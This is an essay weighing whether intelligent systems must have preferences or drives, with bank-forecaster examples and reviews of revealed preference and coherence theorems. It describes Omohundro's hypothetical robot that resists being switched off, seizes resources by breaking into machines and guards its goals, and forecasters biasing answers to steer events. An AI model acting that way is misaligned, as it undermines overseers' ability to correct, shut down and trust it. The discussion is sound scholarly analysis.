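# Does selecting an output imply having preferences, and can there be intelligence without drives?

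## The argument from choosing outputs to having drives

An intelligent system takes in information and produces an output, such as a move in a game, a sentence or a probability. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether this means the system must have preferences. Some think it does, because the system gives one output where it could have given another, and they conclude that intelligence without goals or drives is impossible. Others think a system could be extremely good at answering questions and want nothing.

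Suppose a newspaper asks a forecasting program how likely a run on a certain bank is in the coming week. (In a bank run, depositors rush to withdraw their money, which can ruin even a sound bank because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash.) The program outputs 60%, the newspaper prints the figure, and some depositors who read it empty their accounts. If the output had been 5%, they might have left their money in the bank, so either forecast might have looked right afterwards. The program may want a run, or calm, or to be proved right. Or it may have computed the number from the bank's accounts and the history of earlier runs, without taking into account how depositors would react to it.

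The case for thinking that the program must want something has five steps:

1. Any working mind produces one output rather than another.
2. To do so is to rank outputs, and a ranking is a preference.
3. Outputs have effects, so a preference over outputs is, or becomes, a preference over states of the world.
4. Training and growing skill make such preferences strong and far-reaching.
5. So no intelligence lacks drives.

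Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made an informal argument of this kind in *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay on proposals for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. According to *Oracle AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, he reasons that anything intelligent must choose the correct course of action, so every oracle will behave like an agent with its own goals.

Whether intelligence requires drives matters for AI safety. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to make AI safer with a predictor that has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about, and to leave any actions to ordinary code that people can inspect. If intelligence does require drives, nobody can build such a predictor, and a very capable forecaster might bias its answers to bring about outcomes it prefers.

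### How a forecaster comes to give its answers

A present-day forecasting program would probably be a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights (up to trillions in the largest). To set the weights, engineers choose a loss, a formula that gives high numbers for bad outputs and low numbers for good ones. They then run gradient descent, an automatic procedure that calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. A common loss for a forecaster is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it gave a bank run a probability of 80%, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, if the run happens, and −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, if it doesn't.

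Language models, the networks behind chat assistants, start out in the same way. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. Companies then add further stages. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists training to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, training to shape the model's personality, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a scoring rule gives each action a number called the reward, and training adjusts the network so that its actions receive higher rewards.

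Training produces a policy, a rule that determines which output the system gives in each situation, possibly with an element of chance. The weights then stay fixed during deployment, when a company puts the system to use. A forecaster that learns from records of past bank runs cannot change those runs, so no forecast it makes during training causes or prevents one. Its forecasts reach depositors only in deployment, when the loss no longer adjusts the weights.

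The loss is a tool for setting a network's weights and should not be mistaken for something the network itself cares about. A utility function assigns numbers to options or outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred ones, and whether a trained network has one is a separate question. Levine warns against the same mistake with rewards, because a network that learned by earning a reward often does not pursue that reward once it is in use. In the standard example, researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to move right. Moving right earned the same training score as seeking the coin, so the difference showed only when the coin lay somewhere else.

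### Preference, goal and drive

It is easy to confuse preferences with goals when arguing from choosing outputs to having drives. A preference is a ranking of options that explains or guides a choice. For example, someone who chooses tea because they like it better than coffee has a preference. Preferences need not lead to action, since most people prefer sunshine to rain without trying to change the weather.

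A system has a goal when it selects outputs because of the outcomes they lead to, and selects differently when those outcomes change. A chess engine picks moves that lead towards checkmate, and if the opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. A drive is a persistent tendency to pursue some outcome without being asked. Hunger, for example, makes an animal look for food.

An ordinary chess engine has a goal in this sense but no drive. It does nothing between games, just as a language model does nothing between prompts. If someone closes the program while it is winning, it doesn't resist, because it searches only positions on the board. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry calls it "an unfortunate accident of language" that the word "goal" covers two such different things. He writes that evolved creatures have drives that hold in every context and go with a deep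 impulse towards self-preservation, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context.

In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does. By this they mean that it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes and adapts when obstacles appear, whether or not it has feelings about those outcomes. Wanting in their sense is close to having a goal, though a system that kept steering when nobody had asked it to would also have a drive. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a discussion of the book on the blog Computational Complexity, questions this part of their case, specifically whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

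### The steps applied to the bank

The forecaster clearly gives one figure rather than another, since a program that printed every percentage from 0 to 100 would have forecast nothing. But even a very simple device can give one output rather than another. In *The Road to Wanting*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a thermostat as selecting on-off codes for a heater. They note that it doesn't predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from what happens. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will keep running the heater indefinitely.

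The argument depends heavily on the word "rank". The forecaster may well compare 60% with 5% and choose 60% because it fits the evidence better, but it is far from obvious that ranking figures by fit also ranks them by desirability. A doctor who thinks cancer is more likely than flu does not prefer cancer. A defender of the argument can answer that the doctor does prefer *giving the right diagnosis*, and that the forecaster likewise prefers giving the more likely figure. The defender may be right, but that preference is about the answer, and the defender still has to show that it implies a preference about what happens to the depositors.

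The effects of outputs are supposed to connect choosing outputs to having drives. Suppose a system forecasts a 60% chance of a bank run, and the forecast brings on the run. According to the argument, a system that prefers this answer prefers the world that contains it, including the run. This inference looks doubtful for people, since a judge can prefer the correct verdict and dread the riot that will follow it. But the judge example doesn't refute a weaker version of the argument, which is that a system that training has made accurate may come to select answers because their effects make them accurate. A frightening forecast of a bank run has such effects, since it helps cause the run it predicts.

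Whether training and skill give machines strong preferences is an empirical question, and examples about doctors and judges are of little help in answering it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue partly from animals. They retell the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre's report of a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. Each time she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, and each time she came out, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp learned after two or three rounds to take the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares think that natural selection kept favouring animals with more flexible strategies, which work against a wider range of obstacles, and that behaviour grows more "wantlike" as such strategies build up.

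Soares makes the corresponding claim about AI in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. AI systems of the time were poor at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering, and showed little that looked like desire. He holds that these are "more-or-less the same fact". *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, in the supplement, adds a commercial reason: when AI models have acted a bit lazy, companies have retrained them to push harder, and it is difficult to train a system for useful work without also training it to persevere. If correct, these arguments show that highly skilled systems tend to acquire goals. The claim that every intelligence has drives is much stronger, because it also covers the modest forecaster and every design anyone might try.

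### Omohundro's basic AI drives

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro brought the word "drive" into this debate. In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies even if their goals look harmless. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A drive in this sense need not be built in or involve a bodily urge such as hunger, because it follows from having almost any goal.

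Omohundro illustrated the reasoning with a chess-playing robot in his *AGI-08 Talk* at the University of Memphis in March 2008. The robot's goal is to play chess, and it can foresee the consequences of its actions both on and off the board. It can't play chess when it is switched off, so any course of action that ends with someone unplugging it scores very low against its goal. The robot therefore acts to prevent this, even though no engineer gave it a fear of death.

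The other drives follow from similar reasoning. More energy, matter and computing time help with almost any goal, so the robot tries to acquire them, by breaking into other machines if necessary. A better algorithm would help it in every later game, so it has a reason to improve its own software. It protects its utility function from change, because a later version of itself with other aims might play no chess at all. Omohundro allowed for exceptions to this. A system might rewrite its own values to include revenge, even at a loss to itself, if showing this to others would deter them from attacking. The robot also has a reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who can keep travelling between them, using up time and energy without ending up better off.

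The whole argument depends on how Omohundro defined an intelligent system near the start of the talk, as one "that is attempting to accomplish some goal" through the actions most likely to accomplish it. This definition already includes a goal, and he reasons from having a goal to having drives. His reasoning is strong for a robot whose goal extends beyond the chessboard and which can foresee being switched off, but it gives no reason to think that the bank forecaster has a goal.

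Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on the future of AI, makes this objection in *The Resource Frame* (2026). He points out that arguments for AI drives need the assumption that a system acts on final goals and does not merely reason about them. He grants that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways, and that language models pick up such patterns from human writing, but he denies that survival drives arise by default. Evolution kept only organisms that maintained themselves, whereas training keeps whatever weights do well on the task, and the system's own persistence doesn't count toward the score. Drexler also notes that the burden of proof is unequal, because the claim that *every* sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent is universal, and a single workable design that stays under control is enough to refute it.

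Omohundro's account of drives therefore can't show that every intelligence has drives without a separate argument that every intelligence has a goal. The steps about outputs and rankings are meant to provide that argument, and they start from the claim that giving one answer rather than another is already a preference.

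## When a choice shows a preference and when it does not

Some economists would accept this claim with only small changes. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure. As Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), Samuelson began with what people buy and required only that their purchases be consistent. In the simplest form of this requirement, someone who takes x when y is on offer never takes y when x is on offer. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a stronger condition that also rules out longer cycles, such as choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x. He showed that the resulting theory has the same implications for demand as ordinary utility theory. Economists call a ranking inferred from choices alone a revealed preference.

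Leonard Savage took a similar approach to uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each way the world might turn out. For example, someone who prefers a bet that pays £10 if a certain bank fails to one that pays £10 if a coin lands heads must think the bank's failure more likely than heads.

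If a preference is only a pattern in choices, the second step of the argument is nearly true by definition. Given the same accounts and history, the bank forecaster outputs 60% and never 5%, so it has a revealed preference for 60%. But the ranking its choices reveal is very incomplete. The program never has to choose between only 5% and 90%, so its outputs don't show which of the two it would choose.

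### Preference as a pattern

Johanna Thoma gives perhaps the best modern defence of this approach in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). On her view, to ascribe a preference is just to redescribe what someone chooses or would choose. People act from habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. An economist who treats preferences as patterns of choice can ignore this disagreement and apply the same mathematics to rats and pigeons. The agent only has to respond consistently to what it believes or registers about its situation.

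Thoma also argues that the preferences in economists' models are too detailed to be states of mind. Suppose someone drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. To make these choices consistent, the economist has to divide the options into "coffee on an ordinary day", "tea before an important meeting" and so on. But on an ordinary morning she just likes coffee, and probably has no attitude towards options this specific.

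A forecasting program may still have preferences. But preferences of this kind are of little use for the rest of the argument, which depends on something that could make the program do new things, such as skewing a forecast to keep depositors calm. Thoma does count hypothetical choices, so a pattern can extend to situations that haven't come up yet. But then anyone who says the forecaster prefers calm is predicting what it would do in those situations, and the 60% figure is no evidence for that prediction.

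Critics also object that if preferring tea is the same as choosing tea, the preference can't explain the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by unifying what it explains and doesn't have to cite causes. That may be enough for economics, but a drive should do more than summarise the behaviour it explains.

### Choices and beliefs

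Most philosophers of economics reject the pattern view, partly because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Decancq, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, a review of a 2012 book by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, quotes Hausman's example of Romeo in the tomb. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. She is alive, so he is actually choosing death over eloping with her. If choice defines preference, Romeo would rather die than elope with Juliet. Hausman concludes that a preference is a ranking that covers everything the person considers relevant, and that it produces choices only in combination with beliefs. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he had already urged economists to abandon the notion of revealed preference.

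Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter, but only for describing the options. Romeo believed he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, and his choice does reveal a preference between those. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions for describing options. The description should fit the agent's beliefs, and it should include any feature if believing it absent would change the agent's choice. Beck objects that these features affect the choice because the agent's preferences track them, so anyone who can list them has already used information about preferences.

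Whoever is right about economics, Thoma's second condition creates a problem for the argument about drives. Under that condition, the forecaster's options can be described as "say 60% and start a run" and "say 5% and keep everyone calm" only if the run and the calm affect which figure the program gives. If they don't, its options are simply 60% and 5%, and its choice between them reveals no preference about depositors.

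Amartya Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that choices can't be judged consistent or inconsistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives or values. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) discusses Sen's example of a dinner guest who likes large apples but politely takes the medium one when offered a large, a medium and a small. If the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, although the guest is behaving sensibly. A one-line program that returns the second-largest number in a list follows the same pattern, though it has no manners and no taste for apples. It returns 5 from the list 9, 5, 2, and it returns 2 once someone deletes the 9.

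Dietrich and List think that economists discussing revealed preference often confuse the claim that choices are the only admissible evidence with the claim that preferences are nothing more than choices. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Physicists can detect electrons by the trails they leave in a cloud chamber, but electrons are not just those trails. For Dietrich and List, a preference is a real state whose role is to motivate action, so a machine could in principle have preferences, but only if something in it actually plays that role. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to them, argues that hypotheses about such roles reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. Even if that is correct, the relevant pattern covers what the system would do across a great many inputs, and a single output reveals very little of it.

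### Picking one of two identical tins

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser argued that people often select things without preferring them to the alternatives. They reserved "choosing" for cases where the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences", a phrase Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*. They used "picking" for cases where the preferences are symmetrical. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, notes that their paradigm case was the supermarket shelf. A shopper who wants soup finds two identical tins within equal reach and takes one.

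Philosophers have long resisted this. Leibniz held that some reason always tips the will, even if only through perceptions too small to notice. The social theorist Jon Elster suggested that one option may simply stand out more. Champagne replies that an added cause of this sort turns picking back into choosing, but this seems to concede too much. Perhaps the left-hand tin catches the light and the shopper's hand goes to it. It doesn't follow that the shopper prefers well-lit tins, and few people would pay a penny extra for one. *The Concept of Picking* puts the matter better: when reasons fail to single out an option, the agent falls back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. So there may always be a cause for taking this tin, and still no preference for it. (The shopper here is indifferent, so a penny off either tin would settle the matter. Where a small improvement settles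 nothing there is a preferential gap, which matters for theorems about utility.)

The shopper does prefer having a tin of soup to having none, and philosophers usually build this preference into the problem. Ulatowski, in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, lists it as a condition of the puzzle, and Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, includes it when describing someone who may take one candy from a bowl of identical ones. But it explains only why the shopper takes a tin, not why they take the left-hand one, which is the sort of selection that the second step of the argument is about.

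The same goes for outputs that a program picks at random. Suppose someone asks a program for a prime number below 20, and it finds all eight and picks 13 at random. The result shows that the program applied a test, which ruled out numbers like 12, but it doesn't show a preference for 13 over the other primes. So selecting does not always involve ranking, and a defender of the argument has to claim instead that applying a test is a way of wanting what passes it.

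### Whether every act needs a desire

One might support this claim with the Humean theory of motivation, according to which beliefs alone never move anyone to act. In Thoma's example, someone drinks from a mug because they want coffee and believe the mug contains it. If every intentional act needs a desire, and answering a question is an intentional act, then whoever answers has a desire.

Thomas Nagel replied in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that some of these desires are only a by-product of the explanation. Hunger just comes over people, but the desire to buy groceries comes from noticing that the fridge is empty, and it can be rationally explained just as the shopping can. Similarly, someone may pay into a pension because they see that they will need the money. We can then say that they want to provide for their old age, but for Nagel this may mean only that the thought of their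 future needs moved them, not that a separate desire gave the thought its force.

Michael Smith defended the Humean side in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987). He argued that acting for a reason means having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that disposes one to make the world fit the goal. Such a state is a desire, even if reasoning produced it.

Part of the dispute is about what "desire" means. In *Desire* (1995), G. F. Schueler distinguishes a broad sense, which covers whatever moves a person to act intentionally, from a narrower one in which people often act without any desire. Someone who goes to a dull meeting out of duty wants to go in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense would much rather stay at home. The broad sense guarantees a desire behind every intentional act only because it counts anything that moves people, including a sense of duty, as a desire,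 so showing that an act was intentional does not establish that there was a drive behind it.

The Humean theory also covers only intentional acts, and a sneeze isn't one. On Smith's version, having a goal implies having a desire, so the theory can't show that a system has a goal. Someone who applies it to the bank forecaster must first show that the program printed 60% in order to achieve a goal.

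### Whether believing is itself a goal

Perhaps thinking itself already involves a goal. Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth, and if so, a system that forms beliefs has at least one aim. J. David Velleman's "On the Aim of Belief" (2000) is a standard account. Someone who imagines that it is raining and someone who believes it both regard "it is raining" as true, in a sense, but the believer does so with the aim of regarding it as true only if it is. Velleman allows that this aim may be the person's own intention or may lie in how their cognitive systems regulate their beliefs, without the person intending anything.

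There are good reasons to doubt that this is a goal in the ordinary sense. David Owens pointed out in "Does Belief Have an Aim?" (2003) that ordinary aims compete with one another. A quiz contestant, for example, can weigh the value of a correct guess against the time it takes to think, and decide when to guess. Nobody can decide to believe something this way, however large the prize. Thomas Kelly observed, also in 2003, that people come to believe things they would have preferred not to know, such as the ending of a film they are about to see. If evidence gave people reasons to believe something only because they had the goal of learning the truth about it, a filmgoer who didn't want to know the ending would have no reason to believe a friend who revealed it.

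The aim of belief therefore looks more like a standard of correctness than a goal the believer pursues. A forecast can be right or wrong whether or not the forecaster cares. Looking for evidence is different, since people do that on purpose. A system that regulates its beliefs towards truth normally does so by revising them to fit the facts, which is not evidence that it would change the world to make its beliefs true.

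### Five cases

The views give different verdicts on quite ordinary examples.

| Case | Do its outputs form a consistent pattern (Thoma)? | Does a state in it motivate the output (Dietrich and List)? | Is there an intentional act, and so a desire (Humean theory)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator shows 56 for 7 × 8 | Yes, though only the top of the ranking is visible | No | No |
| A thermostat turns on the heating | Yes | Only on a very generous reading | No |
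| A coin lands heads | No, since the next toss may give tails | No | No |
| A person answers "56" | Yes | Yes, usually a wish to be right | Yes, at least in the broad sense |
| A language model samples a word | Only in the frequencies | The word alone doesn't settle it | Only if the model acts for an end |

It is hard to tell whether a thermostat has a preference, because its on-off codes fit two descriptions. Its set temperature and reading play something like the roles of a preference and a belief. If a stuck thermometer keeps the heater running, one can say that the thermostat wants the room at the set temperature and is mistaken about how warm the room is. One can also say that it matches a code to a reading and that its task has nothing to do with the room.

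A person's answer to 7 × 8 doesn't show a preference for that number, even though this seems the best case for the argument. If a pupil misremembers and says 54, it would be odd to conclude that the pupil now prefers 54 to 56. The pupil still wants to be right but has a false belief. Wanting to be right explains why the pupil answers and doesn't make up a number, but it doesn't explain why 7 × 8 comes to 56. A competent pupil who badly wanted the answer to be 60 would still arrive at 56.

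A language model gives every possible next word a score, and ordinary code turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

Here s(i) is the score of word i, the sum runs over all the words, and T is a setting called the temperature. The code then draws a word at random with these probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The patient died of", and the model assigns 50% to "cancer" and 30% to "pneumonia". If the code draws "pneumonia", that does not show a preference for pneumonia, just as the shopper's reaching for the left-hand tin does not show a preference for that tin.

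The 50% and 30% do rank the words. When the temperature is close to zero, the code almost always takes the word with the highest score. If someone deletes "cancer" from the list, the code takes the next word down, so it meets Samuelson's condition better than Sen's dinner guest does. Economists use the same formula to model shoppers, with utilities in place of the scores. However, in a model that has learned only to predict text, the scores reflect how likely each word is to come next. The model ranks "cancer" first as a doctor ranks the most likely diagnosis first, which doesn't express a preference for it. Later training on human approval changes what the scores reflect, so the same may not be true of a finished chat assistant.

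### Meeting a specification and bringing about a future

The calculator and the text predictor do not select outputs blindly, as a coin does. They select an output because it meets a specification, a condition on the output given the question and the evidence, such as "is the product of 7 and 8" or "is the probability that the evidence supports". A system can also select an output because of the future it will bring about. If x stands for the question and the evidence, a system that follows a specification gives the output a with the highest value of f(a, x), where f measures how well the output fits. A system that selects for consequences gives the output with the highest value of

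Σ P(s | a, x) · V(s)

where s runs over the states of the world that might follow, P is the probability of each state if the system gives output a, and V is how desirable the state is. The formula for fit has no term for what happens after the output.

Suppose depositors become jumpy, and any published figure above 40% will now start a run. A program that works only from the bank's accounts and the history of runs still says 60%. A program that selects its output to keep people calm says 39%. (An honest forecaster that knows about the jumpy depositors may change its figure too, because its own forecast now affects how likely a run is, so a change in the output isn't proof of steering.)

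A specification can be about the future. If a minister asks which measure would best prevent a run, the program has to work out the consequences of each measure. It can still select its answer because that measure would work best, and not because of how the minister will respond to the answer. If the program knew that the minister would do the opposite of whatever it recommended, a program that wanted to prevent the run would name a bad measure, whereas one that only answers the question would still name the best one.

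Selecting correct outputs differs from preferring futures that contain them, though a defender of the argument can try to erase the distinction. Suppose V is 1 for every future in which the system has given an output that meets the specification, and 0 for every other future. Both formulas then select correct outputs, and the calculator seems to have a preference over states of the world. The two descriptions predict the same outputs as long as the calculator can only answer the sum in front of it, but they predict different behavior once a system has other ways to affect the future. A calculator that preferred futures in which it had answered correctly would, if it could, stop people from taking out its batteries halfway through a sum. A rule that only compares numbers with the sum gives it no reason to do so. The rewriting also fails to show a preference because it works just as well for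 the coin, with V set to 1 for every future in which the coin has landed the way it did.

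## What utility theorems say about arbitrary behaviour

We can describe a calculator, or even a coin, as having preferences over futures. This is also a problem for a more mathematical version of the argument about drives, which writers on AI safety call a coherence argument. It starts from the idea that inconsistent preferences are wasteful, as they are for Omohundro's traveller, who keeps going round in circles. A very capable system would presumably notice such waste and stop it. Theorems also link consistent preferences with maximising the average value of some utility function. Together these claims seem to imply that every very capable system maximises a utility function, and a system that maximises something seems to have a goal.

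### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The best known of these theorems dates from the 1940s and comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, so a 60% chance of a bank run with a 40% chance of calm is one lottery, and a run for certain is another. The theorem has four axioms, which apply to any lotteries X, Y and Z:

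- Completeness: the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X. If both are true, it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a gamble that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z to a gamble that gives Y with probability p and otherwise Z, for any p between 0 and 1.
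- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

Σ p(o) · u(o)

where o runs over the outcomes and p(o) is the probability of each.

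The proof derives utilities from the agent's preferences. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the agent prefers calm to long queues outside the bank, and queues to a bank run. Give calm a utility of 1 and a run a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that for some probability, the agent is indifferent between queues for certain and a gamble that gives calm with that probability and otherwise a run. If the probability is 0.8, queues have a utility of 0.8. Independence then lets us replace queues with this gamble in any lottery. For example, an even chance of queues or a run becomes a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of calm and otherwise a run. Every lottery reduces in this way to a gamble between calm and a run. The chance of calm in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery where this chance is higher.

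This theorem assumes that the agent already has preferences. There are infinitely many lotteries over ten outcomes, and the theorem shows that ten numbers can represent the agent's preferences between all of them. As the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the theorem is useful advice for an agent that already has beliefs about probabilities and a complete, consistent ranking of outcomes. It doesn't show whether a thermostat or a forecaster has such a ranking.

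### Twitching as utility maximisation

A defender of the argument might try to obtain the ranking from the system's behaviour. Shah shows that this is always possible, and that it is too easy to be of any use. Let h be the history of everything the system has observed and done so far, and let a be an action it could take next. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system's policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

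A system that follows its policy earns 1 at every step. If it departed from the policy, it would earn 0 at that step and could never make up the loss, because no step pays more than 1. So the policy maximises total utility, whatever the policy is. It could belong to a robot that constantly twitches, or to an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Someone could even have filled in an action at random for every possible history. (If the system tosses a fresh coin at each step, we can set U to 1 for every action that the coin might select.)

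The construction needs repair if the system can affect how many steps there are. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the tenth step, which earns it 10 points in total. If it stayed on, it would lose one point at that step but could earn another at every later step, so its own policy would no longer be the best. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) contains an earlier version of the construction that avoids this problem. The agent earns a reward only if its whole history so far belongs to a chosen set H. Once it departs from H, its history can never belong to H again, so all later steps earn no reward. The paper's purpose was more hopeful than Shah's. It used the construction to prove that if an agent can behave as its users intend at all, that behaviour is the best policy under some reward function.

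If every possible policy maximises some utility function, then knowing that a system maximises one doesn't help predict what it will do. One must already know the policy to write down U. These functions also don't seem dangerous in the way people fear utility maximisers would be. Shah imagines one that mistakenly assigns a 1 instead of a 0 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The mistake would lead to him stubbing his toe but wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

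A twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world, including how to change it, that has no influence on its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but he says this is a fact about the people who build machines, and that intelligence alone doesn't imply having goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that every object in the universe maximises some utility function. It argues more narrowly that if it is a *good idea* to model something as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to whoever models it that way. This is plausible, but it doesn't help the argument about drives, because someone would first have to show that every intelligent system is worth modelling in this way.

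### Limiting what the values can be about

Shah's construction depends on being able to assign value to whole histories. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Richard Ngo, 2019) discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only the traveller's location matters, the $150 is wasted. But the traveller may value a history that includes the round trip, as tourists generally do. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) makes the same point with a joke about an airline that boasts of having exploited a customer by selling them tickets to Paris and back.

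No theorem requires an agent to value states of the world at a single moment and ignore histories. Ngo doubts that such a requirement would be reasonable. For example, a writer may want at least one person to read a certain book in each of the next thousand years. There may be no moment when the state of the world shows whether the writer has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may have been lost.

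AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell think that objections like Shah's miss the point of coherence arguments, which is about goals that lie far from the action. They support this with a toy theorem in which time runs for a fixed number of steps, each action leads to exactly one next state, and only the final state has any value. In the simplest case, the agent can get from any state to any other in one step, and its policy is to stay where it is. For example, a robot could enter any room of a house in a single move, but it never leaves the room it is in.

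Suppose this policy is the best possible one, from every starting room, for some values V over the final room. On its last move, a robot in the kitchen could go to the study but stays, so V(kitchen) ≥ V(study). A robot in the study could go to the kitchen but also stays, so V(study) ≥ V(kitchen). The two values are therefore equal, and the same reasoning applies to every other pair of rooms. But if all rooms have the same value, every policy is equally good, so no preference for some final rooms over others can explain why the robot stays put.

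The robot might still prefer not to move, perhaps to save its battery. The theorem excludes this preference because it gives value to the steps along the way. Shah's U also gives value to those steps. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field, but the laws of physics strictly limit the field in a vacuum, away from the charges. Similarly, a claim that a system maximises utility has content if it concerns things far from the system's own actions.

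The same reasoning applies to forecasts, as an example invented for this report shows. Suppose a program prints "rain" whenever the barometer falls and "dry" whenever it rises, and the barometer is never wrong. Two towns use the program. One has an open-air fruit market that closes if the forecast is rain. The other has an umbrella market that opens only if the forecast is rain. The final state consists of the weather and whether the market is open.

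On a wet day in the fruit town, the program prints "rain" and the market closes. Printing "dry" would have opened it, so V(wet, closed) ≥ V(wet, open). On a wet day in the umbrella town, printing "rain" opens the market and printing "dry" would have closed it, so V(wet, open) ≥ V(wet, closed). The two values are therefore equal, and the same holds on dry days. This makes the program's forecasts inconsistent with any preference about whether the market opens. Forecasts from the fruit town alone would not show this, because they also fit a preference for the market to close on wet days and open on dry ones.

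The forecasts rule out a preference about what happens to the fruit sellers, but they are still consistent with a preference for accurate answers. If the final state also records whether the forecast matched the weather, we can give a value of 1 to every state with a match and 0 to the rest, and the program's policy is then the best one in both towns.

The result depends largely on what the final state records. If it also records the town, then a preference for closed fruit markets and open umbrella markets on wet days fits the forecasts. Ngo raises this point against anyone who hopes to show that an agent is inconsistent. The traveller comes back to San Francisco older and with memories of the trip, so strictly speaking nobody returns to the same state. Somebody has to decide which differences count. The natural proposal is to count only those that matter to the people or processes that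 produce AI systems, which would make one random sequence of twitches the same outcome as another. This seems sensible, but the conclusion then depends mostly on what those people and processes select for. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, also concludes that finding out which goals, if any, an advanced system is likely to develop sometimes matters more than having a formal model of how it decides.

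The toy theorem's proof also no longer works if the agent may be unsure which state it is in, as a forecaster with an unreliable barometer would be.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks that coherence arguments go wrong even for agents that clearly have preferences. The arguments rely on a supposed theorem that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. (A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.) Thornley examined the theorems that people cite for this and concluded that no such theorem exists. Neither the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem nor Savage's theorem involves losses. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they are about degrees of belief. The complete class theorem connects undominated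 policies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is a substantive assumption, even though an agent that has to choose will always choose something. Thornley shows this by adding a small improvement to one of the options. A shopper who is indifferent between two identical tins would then prefer the improved one. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album will probably still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. If so, they weren't indifferent, because the dollar would have made them prefer the egg. They have a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. So an agent that picks one of two options without preferring it may not value them equally either.

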